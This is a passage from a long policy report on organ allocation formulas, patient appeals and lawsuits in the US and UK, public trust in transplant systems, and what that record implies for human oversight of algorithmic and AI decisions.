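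The difference may be medical. A cancer patient with a fairly stable liver is often well enough to cope with a riskier organ, and has good reason to take one before the tumor grows. A surgeon might hesitate to give the same liver to a 30-year-old who needs it to last for decades. Doctors may also have noticed quickly that cancer patients had stopped receiving offers, whereas the age effect was spread across many diseases.

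Discretion therefore corrected one of the formula's faults but not the other, and with little accountability. A patient can't look up how her center chooses among the people on its list, and her chances depend partly on how many donors die in its zone. If she is young and receives one of these livers, she takes on its higher risk of failure, which an older patient with a high score can more easily avoid.

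### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme and consulted patients in the spring of 2025. Patient organizations asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, to count more than five years of survival now that longer records exist, and to include quality of life. They also wanted independent experts to check the formula and NHSBT to explain it clearly. In September NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two online meetings, one for patient groups and one for patients, families and the public.

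PSC Support's response of September 29 sets out the draft's main recommendations. The draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It said the new scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable". It also recommended a tool for patients and others to calculate scores, and a way to appeal decisions about priority. Finally, it proposed bringing cancer and the less common conditions into a single system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses, much like the American liver exceptions.

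Switching from a benefit score to a need score would change less than it seems to, because the present score already mostly measures need. How the score treats age matters more. A need score that still used age to predict death on the waiting list would keep favoring older patients. A score that ignored age would rank the two groups in the Edinburgh study about equally, because their blood tests were equally bad. The researchers found that the American and continental European scores, which leave age out, favor neither group.

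However, if older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood test results, removing age from the score will mean that more of them die waiting. MELD has the same drawback. Britain would be accepting some of those deaths so that younger patients wait less, and whoever adopts the new score should say so. The word "unadjusted" leaves room for a compromise in which age counts for less than it does now.

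Quality of life is also difficult to score. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure it for this purpose. Patients would report their own symptoms, and those who understood the scoring could gain by describing them more strongly. But a score that leaves symptoms out rates patients as no sicker than their blood tests show, even if itching keeps them awake.

PSC Support wanted the appeals process to start immediately, without waiting for the new score. It also asked NHSBT to let centers keep allocating their share of livers until the new system had proved fair. The second request is sensible because doctors can now act on something the formula misses only when allocating those livers. An appeal would at least require someone to record the reason for departing from the formula, and it would be open to patients at every center. As with the American exceptions,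 the review would have to come before the transplant.

The review committee had finished its work by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-authored both the Edinburgh study and the earlier *Lancet* letter on the cancer fault, so one of the formula's critics now shares responsibility for replacing it.

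The announcement gave no date for the new score. PSC Support says that changes to the scheme that NHSBT's own advisers had agreed on were still waiting after more than five years. The charity blames this partly on computer systems that are hard to change, and wants the new scheme to use systems that can be updated quickly. Otherwise, the next fault that a patient group finds could again take years to correct.

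## Whether patients can challenge a result and whether the public trusts it

Sarah Meredith found that she could not appeal against her liver score. A patient's options for challenging a bad result depend on what is wrong with it. The center may have entered a wrong blood test result, the data may be correct but the rule may fit the patient badly, or the rule may be unfair to all similar patients. Different people decide these complaints, and most decisions take longer than a donated organ stays usable.

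| Complaint | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in the United Kingdom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The center, which corrects the record | The center or NHSBT | In time for the next organ, if the patient knows about the error |
| The rule does not fit this patient | A review board, if the center asks, or a court | A national panel, but only on joining the liver list | Hours to weeks |
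| The rule is unfair | The OPTN's Board, the Secretary or a court | NHSBT and its advisory groups, or a court | Days at best, usually years |

### Correcting the data

An American patient who suspects an error has to ask her center, because the center enters the data. At the end of 2025, HRSA opened a telephone line, OPTN 411, for questions about waiting-list status and other matters. HRSA's *Building a Better Transplant System* (2026) reports more than 300 calls in its first month. The line offers information and support, so a caller who learns of a mistake still needs her center to fix it.

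The British arrangement is better, at least as written. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) says that patients can challenge the information it used and "seek human intervention" if they have questions about where they appear on match runs. They can contact NHSBT directly or go through their doctors, a patient group or a charity. NHSBT promises to explain why it accepted or declined each challenge. Meredith's experience in 2023 suggests that the staff who receive such questions also need to understand the formula.

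In both countries, correcting a patient's record affects only later match runs. If a wrong entry kept a patient off an earlier list, the organ has gone to someone else. Patients also need to know about an entry before they can challenge it, and the Houston patients whose records contained donor limits that ruled out every liver did not know about those limits.

Patients often want to know their position on the list, but they have no single position because the computer ranks patients again for each organ. It would be more useful to tell a patient her score, the data behind it, whether her center has marked her as active, and which offers it has declined for her. American centers do not have to tell her about those offers. NHSBT lists as a risk that people may not know how it uses their data to allocate organs.

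### Asking for different treatment

If the data are right and the rule still fits a patient badly, an American transplant center can ask a review board for an exception, but the patient cannot request one herself.

Britain's National Appeals Panel for livers also takes appeals only from centers. It gives a second opinion on whether ordinary patients may join the list, but does not decide where they rank. From 2011 to 2020 it approved 128 of 149 appeals and declined 19, and centers withdrew two. Twelve of the 19 declined patients had cancer, mostly of kinds likely to return after a transplant. Of the 118 adults it approved, 23 did not have a transplant, including ten who became too ill and two who died waiting.

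### Sarah Murnaghan and the age rule for lungs

An American patient whose request fails can also go to court. The best-known example is Sarah Murnaghan, a 10-year-old with cystic fibrosis who was waiting for lungs in Philadelphia in 2013.

Since 2005 the OPTN had ranked lung patients aged 12 and over by a score that took account of urgency. The OPTN left out younger children because it had too few data to show that the score worked for them, according to *Rationing Lung Transplants* (Ladin and Hanto, 2013). Supporters of the age limit also pointed out that adult lungs are often too big for a child. Younger children had priority for lungs from young donors, but these were scarce. They had to wait behind older patients for adult lungs, a pool more than 50 times larger.

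Sarah's doctors asked the OPTN for an exception but did not get one. Her parents then appealed to the press, to politicians and to Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, who declined to intervene. According to ABC News' *Federal Judge Rules for Dying Girl Needing Lung Transplant* (2013), Sebelius said that 40 adults in Pennsylvania were also waiting for lungs and that other children in the same hospital might die without a transplant.

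On June 5, in *Murnaghan et al v. United States Department of Health & Human Services* (2013), Judge Michael Baylson ordered Sebelius to have the OPTN temporarily stop applying the age rule to Sarah, pending a hearing on June 14. He gave two main reasons in a June 7 memorandum for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. First, Sarah's doctor had testified that the rule was arbitrary for children aged 5 to 11 with diseases that adults also get, because surgeons could now cut adult lungs to size with about the same results as in adults. Second, Sarah might have died before the emergency meeting that the OPTN had called to consider suspending the rule.

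At that meeting, on June 10, the OPTN's executive committee kept the rule but created an exception, according to Courthouse News. A center could now ask the Lung Review Board to rank a child under 12 as an adolescent for older donors' lungs, and the child would keep priority for young donors' lungs. The policy text in OPTN (2013) gave the board seven days to decide. Sarah's parents applied the next day, and she soon received two successive transplants from adult donors. Relias Media's *Ethics of judicial intervention in transplant decisions* reports that the board approved requests for both Sarah and another child with a court order, and that the orders then lapsed. No court decided whether the age rule was lawful.

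### Whether publicity bought priority

The court order ranked Sarah by how ill she was compared with older patients, so a sicker adult could still have come first. Her parents' complaint about the rule was also a good one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sarah Murnaghan case ruffles feathers but exposes problems* (2013) found many experts who acknowledged that the rule was unfair, though debate continued over the parents' tactics. OPTN figures that Ladin and Hanto reproduce suggest that children aged 6 to 11 were about 40 percent less likely than adults to get a transplant, and 18 percent more likely to die or become too sick for one. These figures are imprecise because so few children were waiting. But the patients who lost their place to Sarah had been ahead of her only because of the rule, so if the rule was unfair, their earlier priority was too.

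But the order covered only Sarah, and other children had the same complaint. Thirty American children were waiting for lungs, 11 of them aged 6 to 11. Until the OPTN created the exception five days later, another child needed a court order to get the same treatment. Publicity and a lawyer therefore gave Sarah a short head start over children in the same position. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told PBS, in *Appeals process added for kids waiting for lung transplants*, that hiring a public relations firm was understandable for a family but not the best way to allocate scarce organs.

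Ladin and Hanto object that court appeals favor wealthier people and leave judges to make health policy. They prefer the OPTN's own process, which they judge by the "accountability for reasonableness" framework. This framework requires those who ration care to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that people accept as relevant, revise their criteria when new evidence appears, and enforce these conditions. They argue that organ allocation generally meets these requirements, and that its errors come to light because the process is fair.

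The Murnaghan case does not fit that view well. The rule was almost nine years old, Sarah's official request had failed, and the emergency meeting followed a campaign in the press. The OPTN had a process for revising its criteria, but it seems to have acted quickly only because of outside pressure.

Ladin and Hanto were also uneasy about the new exception because a child could benefit only if a doctor applied. They wanted the OPTN to score all children automatically and to consider those who met the size and urgency criteria for older donors' lungs. The OPTN's Board instead made the exception permanent in June 2014 (OPTN, 2014). East Idaho News' *How Many Children Benefited from Lung Transplant Rule Tweak?* reports that only 11 children had received exceptions by March 2014, and five of them had received transplants. Three of the five got lungs from young donors, for which they already had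 priority, so the exception can explain at most two of the transplants. Since 2023 the lung score has given extra points to every patient under 18, with no request needed.

Parents still go to court. In a more recent case, a Philadelphia judge refused to move a girl up the heart waiting list. According to Legal Newsline, government lawyers had argued that "Moving the Child up on the waiting list will move other children down." They also warned of endless litigation that would favor families with lawyers. Both points are fair, but they would also stop people harmed by a bad rule from challenging it, unless those people had a way to do so outside court.

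### Lawsuits over geographic boundaries

Miriam Holman's 2017 lawsuit challenged the rule for all lung patients and ended the use of the zones for lungs. The zones were the service areas of organ procurement organizations (OPOs), drawn to show each OPO which hospitals to work with. They ranged from 4,000 to 800,000 square miles (Glazier, 2018, *The Lung Lawsuit*). Holman, who was 21 and on an artificial lung machine, was less than four miles from New Jersey's service area.

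The judge refused to suspend the rule but gave the health department seven days to review it, and an appeals court shortened that deadline. Over Thanksgiving, the OPTN's executive committee replaced the service area with the area within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. The public could comment only after the change.

Glazier, who sat on the OPTN's Board, defends the speed of the change by arguing that a court would inevitably have ordered one. That is less certain than she suggests, since the judge had just declined to do so. But Holman had a strong case. Yasinski's *Patient's Lawsuit Put Emphasis on 'Urgency' in Deciding Organ Transplants in US* describes a study of 7,131 lung patients listed before the change. On average, similar patients' chances of a transplant differed about twofold between two service areas, while moving up a whole category of urgency multiplied a patient's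 chances by only about 1.5. Among the more urgent patients, the transplant rate in New Jersey was nearly four times New York's.

Liver patients in New York then used a less familiar route, the "critical comment" that federal regulation lets anyone send the Secretary about how the OPTN does its work. The Secretary must consider the comment and can reject it, order a revision or take other action. The patients' lawyer sent one in May 2018 and sued in July. On July 31, HRSA (2018) told the OPTN that it could not justify its boundaries for any organ and ordered it to adopt a new liver policy by December. HRSA added that the transplant community did not have to agree on the policy.

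That deadline left little time to consider public comments. The court record in *Callahan et al v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2020) shows that an analyst circulated about 1,200 of them late on November 1, in a spreadsheet that was "virtually unreadable". The liver committee met at 8:30 the next morning and voted. It never received 17 comments that major institutions had sent by email. The committee recommended one plan, but in December the Board adopted another, known as Acuity Circles, which offers livers to the sickest patients across a much wider area.

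Fourteen transplant centers, mostly in the South and Midwest, and four patients then used the same process to argue the opposite side. They sent a critical comment in February 2019, and HHS rejected it in April, the day after they sued. They pointed to official simulations in which 30 service areas would together lose 519 liver transplants a year but have only seven more deaths, and said this odd result should have made officials doubt the model. The OPTN's analysts answered that sicker patients elsewhere would get those livers.

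In January 2020 Judge Amy Totenberg refused to block the policy, though she called the case "difficult and wrenching". She wrote that the court's task was to check that officials had acted within the law, not to choose the best policy. The patients had also argued that the OPTN had deprived them of a chance of life without a proper hearing. Totenberg did not decide whether the Constitution protects a patient's hope of an organ, but held that even if it does, the chance to comment on the proposals was a sufficient hearing. By that reasoning, a patient who fell ill in 2021 would have had no right to her own hearing on a rule adopted before she needed a liver.

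The policy took effect in February 2020. The Markup's *How a Group of Health Executives Transformed the Liver Transplant System* (2023) reports that it increased the supply of livers in 40 percent of states while reducing it in poorer ones. Alabama, where fewer people reach the waiting list, performed 56 fewer liver transplants in 2021 than before the change. This suggests that the objections should have been considered for more than one night, though it does not show that the old boundaries were fair.

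### Relief for one patient or a change for everyone

A court order for one patient can come in time to help, as Sarah Murnaghan's did, but it moves that patient ahead of people who are not in court and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Changing the rule treats patients in the same position equally, but the change often comes too late for the person who asked for it. Holman had a transplant in January 2018 and died the same month. The Southeast Missourian's *New liver transplant rules begin amid fairness fight* reports that Wilnelia Cruz-Ulloa, a 38-year-old mother who took part in the New York liver lawsuit, died waiting. Doctors had urged her to move to a state with more livers, but the Statesboro Herald's *New liver transplant rules begin amid fight over fairness* reports that she could not afford to.

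Lawsuits over rules are also hard for patients to bring alone. The New York patients' lawyer had also represented a hospital association, and the opposing suit came mainly from hospitals. Both groups of patients had real grievances, but they were heard partly because hospitals also stood to gain or lose. Hospitals don't have the same interest in people whom no transplant center has listed.

In Britain, NHSBT says it passes objections to the relevant advisory group, reports to these groups on each scheme every six months, and holds a full review after five years. Patients can also ask a court to review whether NHSBT acted lawfully. Regular reviews don't require a patient to have money or publicity, but they rely on the reviewers acting on what they find. In 2025 the liver scheme still had the age effect that patients had warned about ten years earlier.

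### What surveys show about trust

In a 2019 American survey, two-thirds of respondents said the transplant system "uses a fair approach to distribute organs". But about half did not trust it to give minority patients and poor people the same chance of a transplant as others, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022).

These answers are compatible, because someone can think the ranking criteria are fair and still doubt that a poor patient will reach the list. The National Academies' committee was troubled by the distrust, and more troubled that people had good reasons for it.

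*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports an online pilot survey that asked 172 members of the British public whether they would accept AI in place of a committee. About 69 percent found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable, and 73 percent said it would not make them less likely to donate. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it would miss important nuances and make care less human. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker above empathy and the ability to explain a decision.

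People may feel differently when the decision is about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only 26 percent when a computer would. The researchers' explanation is that people see themselves as unusual and expect a machine to overlook what is particular to them. The comparison is loose because the study was about diagnosis, not allocation. Still, people may care little about explanations until they need one, as Meredith did.

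### The fall in donation in 2025

Trust matters to patients partly because they depend on strangers to donate. Axios reports that the number of Americans who donated a kidney after death fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, the first decline in more than a decade. This 4.2 percent drop affected patients less than it might have, because centers discarded fewer kidneys and living donation rose. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative, in a report quoted in *Transplant problems and public support for organ donation* (2026), counted 218 fewer transplants from deceased donors and 102 more from living ones, a net loss of 116.

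The decline in donors does not closely follow the news that OPOs were skipping patients. The *Times* investigation appeared in February 2025, but donor numbers held steady until June. That month a Senate investigation raised concerns about patient safety and conflicts of interest at OPOs, and over the summer there were reports of staff starting to remove organs from people who still showed signs of life. Families deciding whether to donate a dying relative's organs probably find such reports far more alarming than unfair treatment of the waiting list. Because both scandals involved the same organizations in the same year, national donor totals are not enough to separate their effects.

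Distrust may not be the whole cause either. Axios reports that thousands of people removed themselves from donor registries, but about 170 million Americans are registered. Even 20,000 removals would be about one in 8,500, far too few to cut donation by 4 percent directly. Refusals by families could have a much larger effect, as could caution among OPOs, which may have pursued fewer difficult cases under regulators' scrutiny. The collaborative's figures show that donation fell but not why, though it says in one place that the scrutiny "may have possibly caused" the fall and in another that the revelations did serious harm to trust.

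HRSA has introduced a form that tracks every potential donor from the hospital's referral to the outcome, and expected all OPOs to be using it by fall 2026. If the form records refusals reliably, researchers could see whether more families are refusing donation or OPOs are approaching fewer families.

### How trust and legitimacy come apart

People can trust a system because they don't know its faults. Between 2018 and 2024, organ procurement organizations skipped patients on the waiting list more and more often, yet donation kept growing. Most of the public did not know about the skipping, so the list could lose much of its authority without any visible loss of trust.

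A public dashboard of skipped patients makes organ procurement organizations more accountable, but gives people a new reason for suspicion. Ladin and Hanto fear that court appeals could reduce donation by making the system look less fair. This concern is serious because fewer donors mean more deaths, but it does not affect whether a particular appeal is justified. An agency that discouraged appeals to protect its reputation might keep the public's trust while giving patients less reason to accept its decisions.

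Trust and legitimacy also involve different people. The supply of organs depends on donors and their families, who can decide to donate without knowing how the ranking works. Patients who lose out bear the consequences of the ranking, and some die because of it, but none of these surveys singled them out. Asking them whether they got an explanation, and whether they could put their case to someone able to change the result, would give better evidence about legitimacy than another poll of the general public.

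## What the record implies for human oversight of AI decisions

Many laws on automated decisions require a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can override the decision in an individual case, so that somebody can change a bad result. Transplantation has long had such people. Surgeons decline organs, review boards grant exceptions, and coordinators have skipped patients on the match run even though policy forbids it. Their record is useful for overseeing AI decisions, but people also do other jobs related to an allocation formula, and some of these mattered more to patients.

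### Four jobs for people

| Job | Example from organ allocation | How it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | A British working group chose to count five years of survival | The liver score left out most of what younger adults stood to gain |
| Checking the inputs | Auditors inspect dialysis records | German doctors reported dialysis that never took place |
| Overriding single cases | Boards grant exceptions for heart patients | Boards approved nearly every request, often after the transplant |
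| Auditing or stopping the system | HRSA counts skipped patients | Regulators knew of the problem in 2022, but had no official count until 2025 |

"Human in the loop" usually refers only to overriding single cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a wider set of roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. None of these roles clearly includes checking the inputs, where doctors in Chicago and Göttingen were accused of cheating.

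Approving decisions one at a time protects only the people whose cases reach the approver. A surgeon approved every liver transplant in Britain, yet the formula's age effect lasted for years. The surgeon decided whether a liver suited the patient who had been offered it, and never reviewed the case of a 30-year-old whom the formula ranked too low to get an offer.

### The case against relying on human oversight

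*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of human oversight. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green's first objection is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help, and sometimes lead people to trust a wrong answer more. Green also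 draws on an old problem in engineering, where organizations automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

His second objection is that a human overseer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it a mere second opinion when critics complain. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Officers were disciplined, although the chief and the vendors had given them the system.

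Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show in writing that the decision is suitable for one and that its staff can really oversee the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would automate most of it, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In the cases between, people should decide unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

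The OPTN already does much of this, and its experience suggests that approval in advance is not enough. A decade of debate about kidney allocation barely addressed geography, and after the OPTN simulated and adopted its 2023 lung score, organ procurement organizations skipped more lung patients than before. An agency using AI would also need someone to keep checking the results, with a duty to act on them.

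Other researchers think oversight can work under the right conditions. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over their own conduct, and suitable intentions. In transplantation, some people have met only some of these conditions. Sarah Meredith's doctors knew how ill she was but could not change her liver score. Coordinators who made open offers had the power to change the outcome, but they were trying to place an organ quickly rather than find the patient with the best claim.

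Green could accept these conditions and still doubt that agencies will meet them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns, as Green does, that oversight can create an illusion of control, and calls for clear roles and tests of the oversight. It acknowledges that such tests are hard to design because legal requirements for oversight are not easily turned into measurable criteria.

### What happens when people overrule an algorithm

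Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overruled 18 percent of its recommendations overall, 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or be arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides made things worse. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the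 court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, about the gap in the example. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

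The better judges had similar backgrounds to the rest, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about another defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

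A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a result more favorable to human judgment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 25 percent of cases when the judge saw it and 30 percent when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it every time would have made them less accurate.

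These studies conflict less than they seem to. In the hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36.5 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25.2 percent. Much of the algorithm's extra error came from recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The algorithm may have ranked defendants reasonably but had the line between release and bail in the wrong place for this measure of accuracy. Angelova and colleagues removed that problem by holding the release rate fixed. If the line was wrong in Dane County, whoever sets the objective should move it, so that defendants do not have to rely on a judge to correct it case by case.

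Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model did worse than the judge. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, finds no evidence that judges rely too much on algorithms. One study it covers found that recommendations became less influential over time. These findings are a good answer to the fear that judges will simply obey a computer, but they don't resolve Green's other worry, that judges who often overrule an algorithm may do so for bad reasons.

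### Advice and independent judgment

Oversight may work better if the person decides before seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with existing data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting false news and predicting rearrest. It compared the usual arrangement, in which an AI system advises and a person decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge the case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

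The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer after the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own opinion, which protected against the AI's errors but was a mistake when the AI was right. Because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, the tie-breaker improved accuracy overall, though it let through more of the AI's errors.

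The better arrangement therefore depends on the overseer's purpose. Including cases without disagreement, the tie-breaker method was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary advice arrangement when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. In 100 typical cases, it would gain about eight correct answers and lose about three. If following a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ordinary advice arrangement is better. Laws that require human oversight are mostly meant to catch the computer's mistakes, so a method that raises average accuracy could still be unsuitable for that purpose.

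People may also fail to notice the kind of error they are supposed to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research center ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals followed the advice equally often whether or not the developers had programmed the system to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias, so in this experiment improving the system did more for applicants than having a person check it. The professionals' own prejudices still affected some decisions.

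Feedback might make overseers better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that telling people the right answer after each case helps them recognize when AI advice is accurate. A bank can give this feedback on loans it grants, because it learns who repays, but a heart review board seldom receives it.

### When overrides helped

Overrides helped most when the person had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as the best bail judges apparently did. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. These results fit the broken-leg argument for limiting exceptions to checkable facts that the formula leaves out. They also suggest that an overseer who sees only the data the AI system used is less likely to improve on its answer than one who can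 interview the applicant or visit the home.

An agency could let only its most skilled staff override AI decisions, but it would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could identify the better judges because cases were assigned almost at random and each judge had at least 100 of them. A similar comparison of transplant surgeons would be much harder because they choose their own patients. Most agencies could make the comparison by assigning cases at random.

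Overseers' incentives matter as well as their skill. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. A likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime, the reverse of what happened to the Detroit officers.

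Public pressure does not necessarily correct this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so the threat of being voted out did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

### What European law requires

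Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

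Green points out that an organization could escape the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. European regulators have said that such token approval does not count. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left with a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that denied having decided anything.

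Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for systems the law classes as high-risk, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse individual outputs, and stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply in August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

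It will also be hard to tell whether an overseer has done the job properly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, for example, the developer and the employer may have different ideas of fairness, so there may be no agreed right answer to judge the overseer against. For now, proving automation bias may require expert testimony. Article 14 does not require an organization to show that its overseers' reversals improve decisions, which is the evidence Green wants before an agency adopts a system.

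### Control over a system and approval of each decision

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Of the four jobs, these guardrails mostly concern setting the objective and being able to audit or stop the system, and they would not require a person to approve each decision.

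A government can have this kind of control while a computer makes thousands of decisions unsupervised. When NHSBT suspended its liver scheme during the pandemic, it stopped the formula from ranking anyone, and it did not need a person to check each ranking beforehand to do that. People can also approve every decision and still have little control over the system, as British liver surgeons did.

Burnham worried about AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction. Case-by-case approval offers little protection against that, because the person approving each output may not notice that the system has changed. But a minister's power to stop the system does little for a single applicant whom it has wrongly refused. She needs someone close enough to her case to change the result.

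The phrase "what we want" also doesn't specify who decides. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future. In the dispute over the lung score, however, patients could not easily tell who had made the decision, which suggests that his answer may not settle the question.

### Where transplant formulas differ from AI

Unlike many AI systems, transplant formulas are published, stable and narrow. Anyone with a patient's blood tests can work out her MELD score by hand and see why it rose. A modern AI model may have billions of weights, and an applicant who was refused could not learn the reason by reading them. MELD also stayed the same long enough for researchers to trace the error that disadvantaged women, whereas developers may replace an AI model every few months, so a fault that researchers find in one version may be gone from the next, or a new one may have appeared.

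Researchers had to run cases through the British liver formula to find its fault with cancer patients, however, even though its weights were published. People can test an AI model in the same way without understanding how it works inside. They can change only an applicant's age or sex and see whether the answer changes, as Ewen Harrison's calculator allowed liver patients to do. The developer or the agency has to give outsiders enough access to do this. Some models also give different answers to the same question, so testers would have to repeat each case many times.

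AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions such as sending messages or making payments, are further from the transplant example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that produces a result for a person to receive. An agent may have taken many steps before anyone looks. There may also be no equivalent of the match run to compare its choices with, because nobody has written down in advance the correct order of actions for negotiating with a supplier or rearranging a hospital's appointments.

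An organization could create a partial substitute by listing what the agent may never do and what it needs permission to do, and by having a separate system record its actions. Auditors could then count violations, though they would still have trouble judging poor choices that broke no rules. The record should not come from the agent, because the reasons organ procurement staff gave for skipping patients proved unreliable.

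Heart boards often voted after the patient had received the heart, and an AI agent that acts in seconds leaves even less time for review. A person should therefore approve irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money abroad, before the agent takes them. If people had to approve every action, they would probably give routine assent, as heart boards did.

Some differences between organ allocation and AI decisions favor human discretion over the latter. Correcting a mistaken tax bill does not raise anybody else's, so the argument for giving the individual the benefit of the doubt is much stronger for many AI decisions than for organ allocation.

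### Machine learning in organ offers

Machine learning can also help with organ offers without deciding who deserves an organ. In *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025) propose using it to decide how many centers should receive a kidney offer at once. If an organ procurement organization asks too few centers, the kidney deteriorates while the organization waits for refusals, but if it asks too many, doctors waste time studying kidneys that will go to someone else.

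The researchers used records of about 20 million kidney offers from 16,408 donors in 2018 and 2019. Their model predicts how many offers a kidney will need from the characteristics of the donor and the patients on the list, and from the centers' past behavior. Given two kidneys, it correctly predicted which would need more offers about 88 percent of the time. In simulations, it cut the average delay from 17.4 hours to 1.6. Nobody has yet shown that it would do this in practice. The data also predate the 2021 change that widened the area for sharing kidneys, so the model would need retraining.

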